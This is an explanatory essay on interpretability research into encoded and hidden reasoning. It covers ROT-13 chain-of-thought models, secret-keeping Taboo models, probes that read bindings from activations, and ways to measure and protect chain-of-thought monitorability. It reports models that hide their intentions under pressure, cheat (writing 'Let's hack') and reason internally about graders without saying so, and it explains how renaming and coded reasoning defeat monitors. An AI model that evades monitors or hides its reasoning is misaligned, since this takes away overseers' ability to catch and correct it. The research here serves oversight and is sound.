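Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained an open model to write every word of its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They trained the model because the open models they tried could not reason legibly in the cipher when asked to.

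The researchers started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. They collected its responses to ordinary requests, converted the reasoning to ROT-13 and left the answers in English. Then they fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these examples, using a small add-on to the weights.

The test had 50 questions about state capitals. One asked for the capital of the home state of America's first woman in space. The model had to work out that the woman is Sally Ride and the state is California before answering Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. The right person appeared in its decoded reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, counting names with small spelling mistakes.

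For each word of the encoded reasoning, Fang and Marks used the logit lens to measure the probability of the English translation at each layer. This probability peaked near layer 58 of 80. At that point the activations still favoured the English word, and the remaining layers turned it into cipher. The lens converts activations into words with the model's own output matrix, which training had left unchanged, and this probably made the English easier to find.

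They also built a probe for each concept without training a classifier. For Sally Ride, they took the model's activation at the end of her name in plain English and subtracted its activations for random words. They compared the resulting vector with the activations along the encoded reasoning and found the highest similarity where the cipher text mentioned her. The gap between her similarity score and that of an unrelated concept was largest near layer 20, far earlier than the logit lens peak. So the model seems to represent the person by the early layers and her English name only later. However, the vector came from the retrained model, so this doesn't show that a probe made before the training would still have worked.

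### Readable words are not readable bindings

Fang and Marks then tried to reconstruct the whole chain of thought without the cipher's key. They took the lens's top-ranked word at each token, dropped repetitions and used a small Llama model to turn the result into readable English. A larger Llama model compared this text with the decoded reasoning and scored it from 0 to 10. The paper presents the scores in a chart. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the study, prints these values, which agree with the ranking in the paper's text.

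| Text given to the grader | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The cipher text itself | 3.27 |
| Reconstruction from layer 40 | 5.69 |
| Reconstruction from layer 58 | 7.73 |
| Reconstruction from the average of layers 54 to 62 | 7.84 |
| Reconstruction from layer 58, confident readings only | 8.51 |

Even the undeciphered text scored 3.27, so the useful part of the scale starts well above zero. The improvement is still large, but the score measures overall similarity, and a text can closely resemble another and still misstate who did what.

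Two of the published reconstructions contain this kind of mistake. One question was about the US secretary of state in 2009, and the model's reasoning correctly named Hillary Clinton. The lens also picked up the fragment "Cond" several times near the words "Secretary State". The reconstruction named Condoleezza Rice as secretary of state in 2009, then continued with the question of where Hillary Clinton was born. In the other case, the model had reasoned that Sally Ride was born in California, whose capital is Sacramento, but the reconstruction gave Sacramento as her birthplace.

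Nearly all the right words were there, but some of the links between them were wrong. The lens produces a list of likely words, much like a bag of words, which cannot separate "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam" from "Ann loves jam, Ben loves pie". The small Llama model had to guess the links, sometimes wrongly. These errors don't show that the cipher model had mixed up the people, since its own reasoning was right in both cases.

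The study is good evidence that the meaning of a name can stay in the activations when training changes the written label, but it doesn't show which of the four outcomes happened to the binding. The questions relied on facts from the model's original training, so any pairs of people and places for the model to bind first appeared in its reasoning. The model may have drawn on its own encoded sentences, as Kudo and colleagues found with arithmetic, but nobody edited the activations to check.

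Fang and Marks point out that their method may have favoured the result. They trained only a small add-on, using translations of what the model would have written anyway, so the model could keep most of its old activations and learn to encipher at the end. They expect that encoded reasoning in real systems would more likely come from reinforcement learning and might not correspond so neatly to English. A cipher is also an unusually simple change of label. Each cipher word has exactly one English equivalent, which the model can compute letter by letter, whereas it can't work out from the spelling of "the baker" that the phrase refers to Ann.

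### Models that keep a word secret

A model that must use a concept without ever writing its usual word is a closer parallel to a forbidden name. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word but never says it, even if the user guesses right. The word appeared nowhere in the training conversations, so each copy had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

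The researchers looked for the word in the activations at layer 32 in two ways. One was the logit lens, averaged over the model's whole response and excluding words that the response contained. The other was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a few features from a large set. Many of the features in this set correspond to recognisable concepts. In a model whose secret was "smile", the feature for smiling was active at many tokens although the word never appeared.

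They compared these with methods that use only text. The table shows how often each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | Uses activations? | Word found |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | No | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | No | 17.5% |
| Begin the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", before the game | No | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | No | 70% |
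| Let another model guess from the hints | No | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | Yes | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | Yes | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 55% |

Reading the hints worked best, as expected, since the hints were meant to give the word away. The scoring in the last two rows is also more lenient than it looks, because five guesses in each of ten attempts allow up to 50 guesses. Still, the methods that used activations clearly found information that the model did not output when asked.

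*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, an October 2025 follow-up by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, corrected a weakness in this kind of experiment. For an early draft, the researchers trained the Taboo models only on the game, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made it unrealistically easy to find. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The May models had also learned only from the game, so their results could be too high for the same reason.

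The new study added two kinds of secret. One model followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, and another gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess each secret. On ordinary requests, the auditor usually guessed better when given words from the logit lens or features from a sparse autoencoder. The same kinds of information barely helped when taken from the models before they were trained to keep these secrets.

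When the auditor asked about the secrets directly, the text-only methods again worked best. Starting the model's reply for it, or having it write the user's next message, revealed more than 90% of the hidden instructions and genders. Almost every method failed on the Taboo models, including those that used activations. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to name its word without representing it internally, so the word is often absent from the activations. Failing to read out information in one task is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it.

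They also noticed that the training had strongly suppressed one English word. Asking for the secret in another language while also starting the model's reply worked notably better. The training had apparently taught the models to avoid a word more than to lose track of a concept. This fits the hope that a penalty on the word "Ben" would leave the model's record of Ben intact.

### When the concept stays and the word is lost

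The secret-word models that Bersia and Gaintseva trained in 2026 can be used to check how the concept depends on the task. Their probes were over 98% accurate but may only have recognised individual copies of the model. They also subtracted the original model's average activation from that of each retrained copy and applied the logit lens to the difference. The lens isn't trained, so it can't memorise the copies. The secret word ranked high when a copy gave hints, but it was much harder to find when a copy refused to answer or did sums, and some of those results were close to those for shuffled labels.

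Another experiment shows how training can separate a concept from its word. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3 8B and others on those from the secret-word copies. They expected an oracle to be especially good at reading the copy it had trained on.

The original oracle did better than oracles trained on the copies. On copies that had been trained only to give hints, it named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy, for example, had trouble reporting "leaf" but could often report "moon".

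The information remained inside the oracle. Using a late layer of the "leaf" oracle, a probe could identify which of the five words a copy was hiding 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the original oracle. But in the logit lens at the same layer, the word "leaf" typically ranked 8,788th, compared with third in the original. Undoing the training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the missing words. This suggests that training changed how the oracle got from the concept to the word.

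This probe, too, may only have recognised the copies. Undoing the training gives stronger evidence because its effect doesn't depend on a probe. Nobody had penalised the oracle for writing "leaf", so training can block a word as a side effect while leaving much of the related information in place.

These experiments can't show which of the four outcomes occurs, because none of the experiments requires the model to bind in Feng and Steinhardt's sense. A model with one secret has nothing to confuse it with, and neither does a model that hides the gender of its only user. Bersia and Gaintseva trained some copies with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", but neither word belonged to a particular person or thing. A test of binding would need something like two people with a secret word each, so that a model could remember both words and still mix up whose was whose.

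### Penalties on names

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf and colleagues (2025) found that models penalised for using characters' names began referring to the characters in other ways, while their task scores stayed roughly the same. The study measured text and scores, not activations.

Steady scores are evidence against a lost record, at least if the tasks required the models to distinguish between the characters. They fit the other three outcomes equally well.

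No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured binding before and after training that penalises names. The image-training experiments measured binding before and after a change in training, but that training didn't penalise any words. For now, any claim about how such a penalty affects binding is an inference.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares two ways of training models to be less harmful. In one, the penalty is computed through a probe on the model's own activations, so training can lower the penalty by changing those activations. The activations grew larger until some passed a cutoff beyond which the training ignored them. The measured penalty could then be low because it no longer counted those activations.

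In the other method, a frozen copy of the original model supplied the reward. The model being trained could change which text that copy received, but not how the copy represented it. In Llama, the size of the activations stayed within 3% of the original in every layer, although a probe lost more of its accuracy in the last layers of Mistral. The text changed far more, and after long training the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless.

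A penalty on written names resembles the second method because it depends only on the text. It doesn't directly train the model to hide Ben from a probe, and the easiest way to satisfy it may be to change the final choice of words. The internal record is therefore more likely to be unchanged, but the evidence is weak. Activations can change direction without changing size, and the experiment was about harmfulness, not who loves what.

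The training method matters too. The cipher model and the secret-word models learned from examples of the text they should write, whereas a penalty is normally applied through reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares the two methods in Qwen models by finding which features a model shares with its retrained version and which only one of them has. Training on examples added many new features and dropped many old ones, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the original set. If training with a penalty had the same effect, a probe from before the training would be more likely to still work. But that study looked at reinforcement learning in general, and Fang and Marks were concerned about training that pushes a model towards a code of its own.

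Both studies also show why comparing one model before and after a penalty would not be enough. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks could alter binding even without a penalty, much as arithmetic training improved Goat's handling of boxes. Researchers would need a second model given the same tasks and the same amount of training but no penalty on names. Any difference between the two models could be due to the penalty, once researchers had also allowed for the effect of the new labels.

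## What does this mean for monitoring?

Developers monitor models to catch harmful behaviour early, and every kind of monitor relies on something staying the same across texts. Suppose a company wants an alert whenever an AI agent is about to share the data of a client named Laura. It could search the agent's chain of thought for "Laura", have another language model read it, or read the agent's activations. The table shows what happens to each monitor if the agent starts writing "the first client" instead of "Laura".

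| Monitor | What has to stay the same | Effect of the new label |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | The label | It finds nothing |
| Model that reads the chain of thought | A meaning that a reader can recover from the text | It still works if the text shows who the first client is |
| Reader of activations | The internal code for people, attributes and the links between them | It may still work, depending on which parts of the code changed |

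A word filter takes little compute, but adding synonyms only helps it catch labels that someone has thought of. A language model can usually work out who "the first client" is if it also sees the text that introduced Laura. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that including the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. One reason is that reasoning models have often stated outright that they planned to cheat, as in one of OpenAI's examples, where the model wrote "Let's hack".

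This kind of monitor fails when nobody can recover the meaning from the text. This can happen when a label acquired its meaning during training, or when the model leaves the person out of its written reasoning. The activations could still contain what the text omits. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a commentary, Anthropic found evidence that its model sometimes reasoned internally during training about how an evaluator would score its work, without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

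An activation monitor also has to detect whether the data being shared is bound to Laura, because separate probes for Laura and for data sharing could both respond while the agent shares Carol's data.

### Reading whole statements from activations

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a monitor that reads bindings and outputs a list of statements such as "Laura lives in Italy". They used Tulu 2 13B, which is based on Llama 2. Each of their texts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, so the monitor has six statements to recover.

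One part of the monitor recognises words using four probes, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. The researchers trained the probes on the activations at layer 20 of 40. Each probe has one direction for each word on its list, which is the average activation for that word minus the average for the category. At every token, the probe outputs the word whose direction best matches the activation, or nothing if no match is close enough.

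Matching each name to its attribute is harder. Feng and Steinhardt's difference vectors can swap two tags, but they don't show whether the tag at "Laura" matches the tag at "Italy", because matching tags may point in different directions. The new method finds the matching directions by erasing the tags and checking which changes restore them.

The researchers started with a text about two people and moved both names' tags to the midpoint between them. They did the same with the two countries' tags. The model could then only guess who lived where, so the right answer had an average probability of 0.5. Next, they added a small vector x to the activation at one name and subtracted it from the other, and did the same to the countries with a vector y. Changing only the names can't help, because the two countries still share one tag. The probability rises only if x and y point in directions that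 the model matches with each other:

F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

F is the average probability of the right answer, and the matrix H records which directions match. We can get H by differentiating F once with respect to x and once with respect to y. The researchers then broke H down into directions ranked by strength and kept the strongest 50 of 5,120. They call the space that these directions span the binding subspace. The similarity between two tokens s and t is

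d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ

where zₛ and zₜ are the activations at layer 15, the columns of U are the 50 directions, and S contains their strengths.

When the country probe finds "Italy", the monitor calculates the similarity between the activation there and the activation at each name the name probe has found. It then assigns Italy to the name with the highest score. The monitor bases the relation on the category, since a country in these texts is always where someone lives, so it couldn't distinguish "Laura lives in Italy" from "Laura was born in Italy".

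Feng and colleagues also tried a more common method, searching for a subspace that lets them swap two people's tags. The subspace they found this way worked for the first and second person in a text but not for the second and third. The binding subspace worked for all three, although the researchers had calculated it from texts about two people. The calculation took about five hours, so developers could plausibly repeat it after retraining a model of this size.

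### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

The researchers trained the probes on texts they had made from a fixed template. They then tested the probes on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each person.

The table gives the percentage of texts for which all six statements were right. It also gives the overlap, which is the number of statements in both the right list and the monitor's list, divided by the number in either. One wrong statement out of six gives 5/7, or 0.71. Finding every word but getting only half of the links right gives 3/9, or 0.33. The probes scored the same on the templates when the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one.

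| Text | Asking the model: all right / overlap | Probes: all right / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% / 1.00 | 97% / 0.99 |
| Short story | 93% / 0.98 | 55% / 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 40% / 0.78 | 26% / 0.78 |
| Template, after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% / 0.49 | 98% / 0.99 |
| Short story, after the same instruction | 4% / 0.48 | 55% / 0.90 |
| Spanish story, after the same instruction | 6% / 0.51 | 24% / 0.76 |
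| Spanish story, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% / 0.00 | 9% / 0.68 |

In ordinary conditions, asking the model works at least as well as using the probes. The probes are useful when the model's answers can't be trusted. Telling the model to answer the opposite ruined its answers but hardly affected the probes.

The Spanish texts are also a partial test of renaming, because they change the labels of the attributes ("manzanas" for apples) but keep people's names. The probes were trained only on English, yet the country probe identified exactly the right countries in 88% of the Spanish texts. The food probe did so for foods in only 58%, so the errors were often in recognising words rather than linking them.

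The last row is the most relevant to training penalties. The researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, then applied the probes to the changed model. The overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.68, still far above the 0.29 that a random subspace gave on Spanish texts before the fine-tuning. So most of the links remained readable in the old code after training changed what the model said about them. Completely correct lists fell from 26% to 9%, so the training also either damaged some of the record or made it harder for the probes to read. But this training taught the model to answer wrongly, not to avoid a name, and it used examples instead of a penalty.

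Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when their answers about it are not faithful. Their experiment on gender stereotypes found an exception. They gave the model texts that stated the genders of two people with different jobs, then compared its answers with the links in its activations. Stereotypes affected both, but affected the links less. An activation monitor can therefore read the links correctly and still be wrong about the text, because the links themselves can be wrong.

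### Someone likes tuna, but who?

The name probe covers 60 common first names, including Anna, Benjamin and Gregory but not Ann, Ben or Greg. Developers can easily add a name if they can collect activations for it in advance, but they can't do this for every label a model might invent.

Suppose a text says that Laura lives in Italy and Carol lives in Japan. The model later writes, "The first client likes tuna." The names, countries and food are all on the lists, but "the first client" isn't. The table shows what the monitor's rule would do, assuming the name probe reports nothing at the new label. These are inferences from the rule, because nobody has tested this case.

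| What the activations contain | Output |
|---|---|
| The new label and "tuna" have Laura's tag, and the monitor also reads the original text | "Laura likes tuna", which is right |
| The new label and "tuna" have a new tag, and the monitor also reads the original text | "Laura likes tuna" or "Carol likes tuna", whichever name happens to score higher |
| The monitor reads only the sentence about the client | No statement, although the food probe finds "tuna" |

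In the last case, the monitor can report that someone likes tuna but not who. A company protecting Laura's data might then know that the agent is about to share someone's data, but not whose. The middle case is worse because the rule always picks one of the names it has found and gives no sign that the match is poor. A safer rule would require a minimum similarity and otherwise report "an unknown person likes tuna".

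Some labels would cause a different kind of mistake. "Cook" is on the list of occupations, so if the model called Laura "the cook", the monitor would treat the word as an attribute and might output "Laura works as a cook". That statement would reveal whom the label refers to, but it would be false if "the cook" were only a nickname.

### Linking a new label to a known person

The monitor could also use the similarity measure to link labels directly, by finding the name that best matches "the first client" rather than "tuna". This would work only if the new label has the same tag as the old one.

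Feng and colleagues found that this can happen in ordinary text. In one example, Greg is in Peru and Laura is in Italy, and the text continues, "The former likes cheese, whereas the latter likes spinach." In the binding subspace, the activations at "the former" and "the latter" matched those for Greg and Laura respectively, even when "the latter" came before "the former". This is direct evidence that a tag can carry over to a new label, but it comes from plots of individual texts. "The former" also means "the one mentioned first", so if the tag records order, the model could get it from the phrase's meaning, which it couldn't do with a label like "the baker".

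A larger test shows how order can interfere. Each text introduced two friends, then said where "the latter" lived before saying where "the former" lived. The monitor's probes got both countries right 44% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%, and matching names to countries purely by order would give 0%. In 78% of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. When they had to give each person a different country, their accuracy rose to 76%. That requirement suits this task, but in real text two people can live in the same country.

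Longer texts would be harder to monitor. Even with three people, the similarity scores didn't clearly distinguish the second from the third, although swapping their tags worked. The researchers suggest that some of the 50 directions contain information unrelated to binding, which adds noise to the scores.

A practical monitor could keep a list of the people it has identified, compare each new label with every entry, and add an entry when none matches well. It could also ask a language model to work out from the text whom the label refers to. If the two methods disagreed, a person could review the case. None of this would help much if the model gave "the first client" a new tag and stored a link to Laura's tag elsewhere, since the monitor would then have to find and follow that link too.

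### The case for leaving the chain of thought alone

Each of these methods has gaps, so developers have a reason to keep the written reasoning as informative as they can. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that this source of information may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cited that recommendation. It stated that the company had put no direct optimisation pressure on either model's chain of thought, partly so that other developers could monitor it. As another reason, it cited OpenAI's own research, in which models under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" learned to hide their thinking while still misbehaving.

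Penalizing a name rewards the model for removing a word that a monitor might need, whether or not the model's behaviour changes. Skaf and colleagues' models responded by referring to the characters in other ways. A language model might still follow these references, but the developer's word filter would no longer work, and oversight would not have improved. Activation monitors can also become less reliable if developers train models against them.

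The chain of thought can become less informative even if developers leave it alone. In November 2026, OpenAI called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more capable. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

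Developers also differ in how much they rely on the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on chain-of-thought monitoring, so protecting it was not a top priority. According to the commentary on the Mythos system card, the reward code accidentally had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning cases, and Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was. A developer that decides not to reward or penalize the reasoning therefore also needs to check that its training code follows that policy.

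### Reasons to shape it anyway

The gpt-oss card warns that raw reasoning can contain made-up content and language that violates OpenAI's safety policies. It recommends filtering, moderating or summarising the reasoning before showing it to users. A developer could do this instead of training the model to reason more presentably or, for privacy, to keep clients' names out of its reasoning. For example, a filter could replace "Laura" with "the client" on the screen while an authorised monitor still reads the original. This kind of renaming couldn't affect the model's bindings because it wouldn't change the weights.

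Readability is a stronger reason for training the reasoning itself, because a display filter can't make reasoning readable if nobody can recover its meaning. If developers reward only the final answer, nothing requires the reasoning to stay in plain English. Fang and Marks warn that it could become compressed or turn into a code, and they cite a report that GPT-5 used words such as "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear reason.

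Training pressure on a model's reasoning doesn't always backfire. In OpenAI's experiments, including a monitor's judgement in the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents as long as the pressure was light. It is hard to tell when the pressure has become too strong, because a model that has learned to hide its intentions also produces reasoning that looks harmless.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way to shape a model's reasoning without training against a monitor. They reward the model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents.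 Monitorability improved in all three.

This objective is nearly the opposite of a penalty on a name, because it rewards the model for including information rather than for leaving something out. But mutual information doesn't depend on labels, so it would be the same if the model always wrote "B" instead of "Ben", or even if it wrote all its reasoning in a perfect cipher. The objective alone can't keep familiar names in the text. The reported improvements suggest that models that start out reasoning in ordinary language don't drift into a code straight away, but developers would still have to check for it.

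### How developers might notice a change

One way to check is to measure how well a monitor works before and after a round of training. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test datasets for this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with code for a measure called g-mean², which multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it lets through. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and lets through 90% of harmless cases scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores 0.

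A fall in this score would show that something had changed without identifying the cause. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures that could narrow it down. Each compares the probability of the model's answer after its original reasoning (p) with the probability of the same answer after a change to that reasoning (q).

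Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q), where q is the probability when the model is told not to reason.

Substantivity uses the same formula, but q is the probability after equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem.

Paraphrasability is (log q − log p) / −(log p + log q), where q is the probability after another model rewords the reasoning.

For example, if p is 0.9 and the probability without reasoning is 0.1, necessity is about 0.91. The next table shows the scores that Liu and colleagues expect.

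| Kind of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Written in a code | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Done internally while the text is about something else | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Written to justify an answer already chosen | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

To test the measures, they trained versions of OLMo 3 7B Think to show each problem. The version trained to use coded reasoning is an example of renaming, because its training texts for a task about finding the largest island in a grid replaced "1" with "minnow" and "island" with "reef". Over the course of training, each measure detected its intended problem. The signal for coded reasoning was clearest early on and sometimes faded later, so a single check at the end of training could miss it.

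That signal was also small. The coded model's average paraphrasability was between −0.020 and −0.048, depending on the paraphrasing method, with a standard deviation between 0.043 and 0.059. If the original answer had a probability of 90%, a score of −0.048 would mean that rewording the reasoning lowered that probability to about 89%. Developers would need to average over many texts to notice the drop.

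The paraphrase test could help distinguish a harmless new name from a private code. If the text makes clear that "the first client" is Laura, rewording the text should leave the answer intact and the score near zero. If the label works only because of a convention the model learned in training, replacing the label should make the answer less likely. However, the paraphrasing model might mistake the label for an ordinary name and keep it, and the test would then miss the code.

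The measures have other weaknesses. Removing or replacing the reasoning can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, which can change the scores even if the model's reasoning is healthy. Liu and colleagues also use the model from before the additional training as their healthy baseline, although it may already have had problems. They stress that good scores don't prove that the reasoning is faithful.

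A model can answer "Who loves jam?" without writing out its reasoning, so necessity could be near zero there even if nothing is wrong. Liu and colleagues chose problems that a small Qwen model solved at most 18% of the time without reasoning and at least 92.5% of the time with it. A test for renamed people would need similarly demanding problems, perhaps with many people whose possessions change several times.
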